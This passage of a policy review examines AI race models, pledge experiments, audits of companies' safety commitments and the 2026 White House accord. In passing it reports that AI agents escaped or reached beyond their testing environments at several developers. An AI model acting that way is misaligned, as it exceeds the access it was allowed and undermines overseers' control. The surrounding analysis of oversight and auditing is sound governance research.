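| Honest pledger | Yes | Safe if the rival also pledges, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| Punishing pledger | Yes | The same, but punishes a rival that breaks the pledge |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

With a risk of 0.5 and no punishment, the earlier figures give two honest pledgers 51 each, ignoring the small deduction for making a pledge. When an honest pledger meets an open refuser, both work unsafely and earn 38.5, so the pledger does no worse than the refuser. The pledge thus protects safe developers from rivals that openly refuse it, but not from cheats, which sign it and then work unsafely. A cheat that meets an honest pledger earns 76.2 and leaves the pledger with 0.6. Others copy the cheats until everyone signs the pledge, nobody keeps it, and all earn 38.5.

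Punishment changes this result by changing who wins the race. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The punisher still finishes first, so the cheat loses the prize. In a second example, punishing stops the punisher completely, and the cheat still reaches the finish, though later than it would have without punishment. Punishing pledgers become the most common type in the lower part of the conflict zone in both examples, but some cheats survive when punishing stops the punisher. Honest pledgers add to the difficulty because they benefit from the punishers' efforts without losing speed themselves.

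An outside institution can punish cheats instead, so that no competitor has to slow itself down to do it. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations. The results are much the same, except that a weaker penalty that only slows the cheat to a safe developer's speed leaves more unsafe work in the conflict zone.

Han and colleagues prefer the pledge system to a rule that punishes all unsafe work. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 69.3 per round and two safe ones earn 51, so punishing all unsafe work would push developers towards the lower payoff. The pledge system does not punish developers who openly refuse to pledge, so they can continue unsafe work.

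That argument depends heavily on counting payoffs per round, as if a team that finishes early could immediately start another equally valuable race. Over a single race, two safe developers collect 5,100 each, and two unsafe ones collect 5,133 each before accounting for the risk of disaster. Even a one per cent risk would make safety the better joint choice. Neither payoff includes harm to people outside the race. In their 2019 paper, Han and colleagues tested a disaster that also hurts the rival, but this made little difference in a short race. If an accident with a frontier model could injure outsiders, the case for letting developers opt out becomes very weak.

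### Who could punish a broken pledge

Despite its title, the 2021 paper describes commitments that are voluntary only until a developer makes them. They are more like contracts than like the Paris Call or the White House accord, which set no penalty for a breach. The version of the model without punishment fits those two agreements better, unless someone else punishes breaches.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, suggest that rivals could report misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refuse to share knowledge and collaborate. Refusing to collaborate hurts only a company that needs the collaboration. An offender reported to the media may lose some customers, but the model gives little reason to expect this to matter when the prize is large. Rivals also have a motive to accuse each other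 falsely, which makes their reports less credible than an embedded evaluator's.

Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could slow a developer by limiting its computing power, which would have the same effect as punishment in the model. But they would lose revenue from a very large customer, and some of them also build frontier models. Governments can also limit computing power through export controls, and they can delay a release. By the model's logic, a delay should deter a company more than a fine of the same nominal value, because it threatens the company's place in the race.

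Han and colleagues think companies could use legal contracts to enforce safety agreements. A contract between two American developers could work if it described safe conduct precisely enough for a judge to apply. A contract between an American and a Chinese developer would need courts in at least one country to act against a company that its government may want to win the race. Companies' attempts to agree on a joint pause face the same obstacle.

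As an alternative to punishment, the 2020 model lets a safe developer reward another safe developer by helping it go faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. If the help adds 3 to the recipient's speed and slows the giver by 1.5, rewarders can compete with unsafe developers once the risk exceeds about 0.44, instead of the usual 0.78. But a safe developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than the one that helps it, so rewarders remain rare. Han and colleagues find that punishment usually reduces unsafe work more. They still consider rewards the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, because rewards do not suppress low-risk innovation.

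### A race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, to play a version of the race, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other person. A safe choice moved the player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half. The immediate payoffs were those of the model: each player received 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe; otherwise, the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

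Unsafe choices also added to a player's risk of losing everything. A player who was unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their conduct in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

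After seeing early results, the researchers added the 10 per cent group, whose members were unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is less informative because the groups played at different times, and South Africans made up about two-thirds of the 10 per cent group but less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

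The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict. In one analysis, players' odds of acting unsafely more than doubled if their opponent had just done so. The link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others. Part of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

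The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had acted safely, players who were behind were more likely to act unsafely, but this result was significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just acted unsafely, the estimated effect was reversed, with more unsafe play by those in the lead.

The rules gave trailing players a reason to hurry. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, so someone who expected to lose had little to fear from an unsafe choice. A lead of half a step was also enough to win. In a nine-round race at the 60 per cent level, one unsafe choice would beat an opponent who was always safe, at a risk of under 7 per cent. The value of such a small lead may help explain why players paid more attention to each other than to the maximum risk.

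To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model that included players who copy their opponent's previous move. In their main example, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 60 per cent is to open with an unsafe choice and then copy. At 90 per cent, it is to open with a safe choice and then copy. If developers behave similarly, visible safe conduct early in a race could be valuable. But the researchers designed the model after seeing the data, so it explains the pattern without testing it.

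### Experiments on pledge and review

Economists have studied pledges more directly in games about climate change. Under "pledge and review", the approach of the Paris climate agreement, each party announces its own contribution and the others assess it. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach with 195 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of five.

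Each student had five chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe cost each member €20. Above 50, the chance of catastrophe fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The 10-cent chips alone could not prevent it. The group chose a target, members announced pledges, and then they contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, members also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

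In every version, pledges fell short of the target on average and contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews raised pledges and, in two of the three versions, clearly raised targets, but they did not significantly raise contributions. Reviews at the end produced the best result. Groups in that version contributed 19 per cent more than groups without reviews, and their average chance of catastrophe was 62 per cent, compared with 84 per cent. An effect of that size would matter, but with only ten groups in each of these two versions, the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from chance.

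Low pledges reliably predicted low contributions, but high pledges were a less reliable sign of high contributions. The six worst groups, which all contributed 50 chips or fewer, had pledged about 75 on average. These groups typically had one or two members who gave almost nothing in the first stage, and others then cut their contributions. Only one of the eleven best groups had such a member.

Fines for breaking promises can make people keep them, but may also make people promise less. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, ran an online game with 371 participants from the National University of Singapore's subject pool. Players in groups of three each decided how much to produce, knowing that producing more would raise their earnings but also the risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's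 earnings for the round. The group would do best if each player produced 19.2 units, while purely self-interested players would each produce 25.8.

In some versions, players proposed their own limits, voted on them as a group and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. Some of these versions fined members for every unit above their limit. Without fines or peer ratings, members kept their pledges 90 per cent of the time, and fines raised this to 98 per cent. But average production was between 23.2 and 24.0 in all six versions, including the one with neither pledges nor ratings.

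The players' pledges explain this result. Only a third of pledges were below the player's previous level of production when there were no fines or ratings, and fewer than a fifth were when there were fines. The average pledge was higher than the average amount produced, so most players could keep their word without changing how much they produced.

In Han and colleagues' model, a pledge always means working safely in every round, so a company cannot avoid punishment by weakening its pledge. In practice, companies usually write their own safety pledges, and a credible penalty could lead them to choose vaguer wording or easier targets next time. A high rate of compliance would then be weak evidence of safety. Punishment works as the model predicts only if someone other than the company decides what the pledge must contain.

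Earlier experiments that Del Ponte and colleagues review support this reading. In one, groups that negotiated a single commitment for all members contributed more than groups whose members each chose their own. In another, by Cherry and McEvoy, members paid deposits that they lost if they broke the agreement, and contributions rose when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. However, another laboratory test found that pledge-and-review bargaining, in which participants choose their own pledges, improved efficiency, possibly because willing cooperators could test their partners without risk.

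### From players to companies

None of these experiments combines a race with a pledge that players can be punished for breaking. Fernández Domingos and Han tested no pledges, and the climate games had no winner-take-all prize. Han and colleagues' central result about punishment therefore rests on mathematical modelling and on experiments with a different kind of game.

The model's thresholds also depend on numbers that nobody has for frontier AI. A developer might get a rough value for s by estimating how much time its safety tests take. The probability of a disaster is far more uncertain, and it would vary with the AI system and the precautions a company skipped. The model also allows only one choice between safe and unsafe, while actual safety work consists of many separate decisions, some of which may take almost no time. A company might keep a pledge to report incidents long after dropping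 a pledge to delay a release.

The pledge model also assumes that punishers notice every breach, and participants in the 2026 experiment saw their opponent's choice after each round. Real competitors instead see finished products and selected test results. If a developer cannot tell whether its rival skipped a test, it may assume that the rival did, or punish a company that kept its pledge. The games therefore probably overstate how well pledges work without independent verification.

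The experiments may be too pessimistic in other respects. A volunteer on Prolific plays one anonymous race for a few pounds and never meets the opponent again. Companies know who their rivals are and remember how they behaved. They also have employees who may object or leave, and customers who want reliable products. They can lobby for a law that binds all of them, which none of the games allows. However, investors may put more pressure on companies to move fast than participants put on themselves. A laboratory game cannot show which of these pressures is stronger, and records of what companies did after making pledges are better evidence.

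The imitation process also fits frontier AI poorly, because Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that copy success over many encounters, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. One chief executive's decision could change the outcome, and this effect would not be visible in a population average. The model is more useful for ranking remedies, such as penalties that affect speed against those that affect only income, than for forecasting whether a particular company will cheat.

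### Whom the public would trust to make the rules

An outside institution can punish companies more easily if people accept its right to do so. Researchers have measured this acceptance with surveys and survey experiments. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint design, in which people choose between hypothetical arrangements with varying features, to estimate how much each feature matters. Respondents preferred government authority over AI to private authority. The preference was stronger among people who knew more about AI and among those who trusted their national government. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government, though these comparisons between subgroups were exploratory.

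In *Lending Legitimacy to Corporate Digital Responsibility*, Yoganathan, Osburg and Janakiraman carried out four studies, including an analysis of multinational survey data and an experiment with Facebook advertisements. They report that customers do not think service firms use AI responsibly and would rather have governments than firms regulate it. A company that wants credit for its safety pledge may therefore gain from public oversight of the pledge, even if it would prefer none.

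People who prefer government to companies may still want government to share the oversight of AI. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND and found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Respondents considered American dominance in AI very important, but they preferred oversight by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships. These preferences leave more room for non-national actors than a simple choice between state and company would, and they differ sharply from the position the US delegate took at the Security Council.

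People can also support an institution in a survey without having much confidence in it. In an older survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe found only low to moderate trust in governmental, corporate and multistakeholder bodies to manage AI. Respondents in these surveys did not have to accept higher prices or slower products in exchange for oversight. Their answers suggest that the public would back legislators who threatened companies with penalties, but they do not show how many voters would still care about the issue at an election.

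## Audits of whether AI companies kept their pledges

Researchers who audit AI companies' pledges have to rely mostly on what the companies publish. Several groups have checked the pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. They found that companies usually did what was easy and visible, but there was much less evidence that they did the rest. Four large developers have since weakened or dropped the most demanding pledge, which was to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

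### How an audit from public documents works

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit so far. It turns eight broad commitments into a rubric of 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. For example, companies promised in one commitment to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and the rubric has a question for each of these four promises. The paper also sets criteria for a yes. For the first of the four questions, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

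Next, they searched for evidence in the companies' blog posts, technical reports, product policies and safety frameworks. An AI search tool suggested further documents, which the researchers read themselves. They stopped at the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, so each company could influence its own score by deciding what to publish.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on 30 questions. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Since roughly half the final answers were yes, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgement, and a difference of one or two questions between companies means little.

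The main weakness of the method is that a company that protects its models well but keeps the details secret scores zero, the same as one that does nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures confidential. Wang and colleagues accept this, but think companies could disclose more without harming themselves.

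Scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind.

A year after the first pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about them, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that the answers broadly matched their paper's findings, with more evidence of safety testing and watermarking than of sharing information. This makes it less likely that secrecy explains all the low scores, though companies' answers to a reporter are no easier to verify than their blog posts.

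### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, protect model weights, and earn public trust through reporting and research. The testing was to include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The promises were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

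OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The table shows how much the results varied between promises.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
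| Join or set up a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also a way to advertise them. A pledge to join an organization is easy to keep and may change little. Every company qualified as a member of an information-sharing forum because it had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but fewer than half could show that they belonged to a forum where members shared information about risks.

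Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores.) Some of the eleven largely use other companies' models and had few weights to protect. Others may have scored zero because they keep their security measures secret. The next-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a weaker explanation there, because outsiders need to know about a reward scheme for it to attract reports.

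All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored between 67 and 83 per cent, and no other company scored above 60. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the companies that joined in September 2023. But six of those seven were the Forum members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, so signing early does not seem to have helped much by itself. Forum membership may have helped, since the association publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments, but its members also include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write reports and the most reason to expect scrutiny.

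Wang and colleagues' most important finding is that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies' public promises to the White House or to tell the public what had been done. The audit appeared two years after the pledges, and the four university researchers who conducted it had no power to demand documents. They could not tell whether the companies had acted because of the pledges or would have done the same things anyway.

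### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, as described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit in February 2025.

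Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that later signatories brought the total to twenty. The signatories included Chinese developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax as well as the big American companies, so the pledge was more international than the one made to the White House.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies after the deadline. In its tracker, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The highest grade was only a B-minus, for Anthropic. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could therefore meet the commitment to publish a framework without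 making clear when it would hold back a release.

Few companies that missed the deadline published a safety framework afterward. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed eleven published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one of them a draft from xAI. Late that year, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had none. No government had said what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

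The frameworks also differed on the hardest promise, which was to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and finds that eight set conditions for halting. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had set none. Omitting them is not strictly a breach, since a company could instead refuse to deploy a dangerous model after building it. But a dangerous model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from their testing environments in July 2026.

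*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. These scores are not comparable with the White House scores, because they measure the frameworks against an outside standard rather than against the companies' promises. Stelling and colleagues' more serious criticism is that the wording is often too vague for anyone to establish whether a company has kept its word.

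### Companies that weakened their promises

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published the most recent broad assessment, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in July. Reviewers graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C-plus, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

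Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. All four were among the eight companies in METR's comparison that had set conditions for halting development, the strictest version of the promise, so half of those eight had retreated from it within about a year and a half.

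The race models would predict this, since a pause sets a company back far more than publishing a report does. The companies may have been right to retreat, because a careful developer that stopped alone might hand the lead to a careless one. But the Seoul commitments that governments welcomed made no exception for that case.

A company that deletes a promise before breaking it appears to have complied if auditors compare its conduct only with its current policy. Auditors can avoid this by keeping the original text and scoring the company against it, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments. This is harder with the Seoul promises, because each company set its own thresholds and could revise them. Each of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison described how the company would update it.

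The index measures change over time only roughly. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had put the two only 0.07 points apart in December, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI's drop from a D to a failing grade is more informative than its change in rank. OpenAI slipped from C-plus to C, while Anthropic's grade did not change.

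### The New Delhi commitments

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Neither of the two commitments deals with dangerous models, although Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as safety commitments. In the first, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains that the data should help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. The second was about testing how well models work in different languages and cultures. Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen took part alongside the global companies.

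Only the first commitment is easy to check. Business Standard reports that companies pledged to publish their statistics by the next summit, either directly or by contributing to an international effort. An auditor can see whether a company has published something by that date. But the companies set no minimum level of detail, so one that gave a few figures to a joint project could claim to have complied.

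The language commitment is much looser and leaves auditors with almost nothing to score. Companies "aspire to improve" their models' performance across languages, and will test a subset of languages with tools and benchmarks of their choice. A company that tested two languages with its own method could claim success as easily as one that tested fifty. The loose wording may have been needed to get so many companies to agree on a topic that matters to countries whose languages AI developers have neglected.

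### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives signed an agreement with President Trump after a meeting at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", so the two names in press reports refer to the same document. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general, and "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is the subtitle, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) confirms.

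The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments. No Chinese or European developer took part.

The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, contains four undertakings:

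1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
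4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

Recent incidents prompted the concern about hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their testing environments.

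Critics have focused on the pact's verbs. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike out both words, because nobody can prove them false. The signatories use "will" only in promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is a good criticism of the main passage, but it overlooks a vague promise in the closing lines that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

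The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord serves for now as a substitute for legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met with the six companies and set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The table shows the dates alongside what an outsider could check.

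| Undertaking | Date | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Whether the company has announced a process, but not whether the controls work |
| Internal team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company says that it has one |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is, if the company discloses it |
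| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports the meeting |

These dates make the accord much easier to audit than it was in September. Oddly, they also require companies to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could help write the standards, but they would then be assessing their own work. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that companies must monitor, according to a Chinese summary of the meeting, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

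The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing them are unknown. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, which is more accurate, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies do not have to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and keep any critical report private.

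It will be difficult to tell how much the accord changes. Many developers already had internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and several, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to using independent evaluators. The accord may be a bigger change for the government than for the companies. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do independent evaluations, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An official endorsement could make evaluators' work easier even if the accord doesn't lead any company to hire one.

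### Could consumer-protection law enforce a promise?

Some lawyers think such pledges are less voluntary than they look. The argument dates back at least to July 2023, when *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued, four days after the first White House commitments, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce them.

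American law forbids companies to deceive consumers. A company that falsely tells the public an independent auditor checks its safety controls misleads customers, who may choose its products because of that claim. The FTC can act against the false statement even if no law requires audits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies the same reasoning to the 2026 accord and welcomes it as a way to give self-regulation some force without new rules.

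The argument works best for pledges that can be checked as plain facts, such as whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December. It is harder to apply to a pledge of "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide what counts as robust. A company could also argue that ordinary customers never read the accord, or that it honestly intended to comply and later changed its mind. Companies that never signed have made no promise to break, so a new developer could ignore the accord.

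Enforcement would also depend on the administration in power. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the AI task force and has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at leading AI companies. Baker Botts links that investigation to the recent hacking incidents, not to breaches of the accord. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but his task force later decided to set up a law-enforcement committee that includes it, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Cato worries that an administration with no defined limits could instead use the accord to punish companies it dislikes.

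Consumer law therefore gives these promises some legal weight, but much less than a binding obligation with a known penalty. A deception case usually takes years, and a company racing its competitors may care more about the next few months. The threat of a case could also lead companies to promise less, as the players who faced fines did in the Singapore climate experiment.

### Features of pledges that companies keep

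Companies have most often kept pledges to produce something specific and public. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by late 2025. Auditors found less evidence that companies kept open-ended promises, such as empowering safety teams. This is partly because auditors who rely on public documents will find more evidence for promises to publish. But that doesn't explain the results for the other eight Seoul signatories, because auditors are very unlikely to have missed a published framework.

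Whether companies keep a pledge seems to depend at least as much on what they give up by keeping it as on how precisely it is worded. Companies had commercial reasons to describe what their models could do and little to lose by joining a consortium. The promise to pause was specific, and several companies had written it into their own frameworks. Four of them still weakened or dropped it, although the precise wording made this easier to notice.

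Pledges also work better when they fit the company. Wang and colleagues recommend separate commitments for companies that build models and companies that mainly use them, so that a company isn't credited for labelling AI images when it generates none, or scored zero for not securing model weights it doesn't have. They also recommend that governments specify what evidence would show compliance and ask companies for a public report about six months after signing. Deadlines also help. Some Seoul signatories missed theirs, but having a set date allowed The Midas Project to name them.

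Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also scored higher in the audit of the White House pledges, though this may reflect company size more than peer pressure. The audit covered only 16 companies, six of them Forum members, which is too few to separate the two explanations.

The records provide the least evidence about independent checking, the feature that most people would expect to matter. Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments gave an outside body the right to inspect companies, so there is no group of inspected companies to compare with the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which would uncover evidence that public documents don't contain. Embedded evaluators could uncover more. The accord's auditors could provide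 the first comparison in 2027, if the companies that hire them let them publish their findings.

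## Attempts by companies and their staff to slow development together

A company that pauses alone may let a rival take the lead, which helps explain why, by July 2026, four large developers had weakened or dropped their promises to pause. Each company would lose much less by pausing if its rivals paused too. In 2023, researchers outlined a way to arrange a joint pause, and in 2026 employees and chief executives of the leading companies publicly took up the idea.

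### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in which a failed safety test at one company stops work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
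3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This scheme takes effect only when a model fails a test, whereas a general moratorium would stop every company regardless of test results. But Alaga and Schuett did not define a failed test or say how similar two models must be for work on both to stop. These gaps leave the scheme open to abuse, since a company that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up, and the leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors.

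The scheme has four versions. In the weakest, companies make no commitment and only public pressure makes them pause. In the second, they sign a contract with each other and pay a penalty if they break it, though a company could decide that continuing was worth the penalty. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, who runs the tests, tells the other companies when one fails, and decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause, and a regulator can impose fines. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between effectiveness and what companies might accept, but they eventually wanted a legal requirement.

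They also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, could require companies to pause when any member's model fails, as a condition of membership. The Forum helps its members share information about risks and publishes guidance on keeping safety commitments, but there is no sign that it coordinates how fast they develop models. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legal permission to discuss a pausing rule, which suggests that the Forum's members had not already accepted one.

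Alaga and Schuett stressed competition law more than any other obstacle. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. To reduce the risk of breaking these laws, developers could make separate promises without discussing them with each other, and an auditor could pass on news of failed tests so that rivals never talk directly.

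*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains the problem under US antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For other kinds of collaboration, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A pact to slow development could count as a limit on output, and a safety motive would then be unlikely to make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that would not slow the race between them.

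### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

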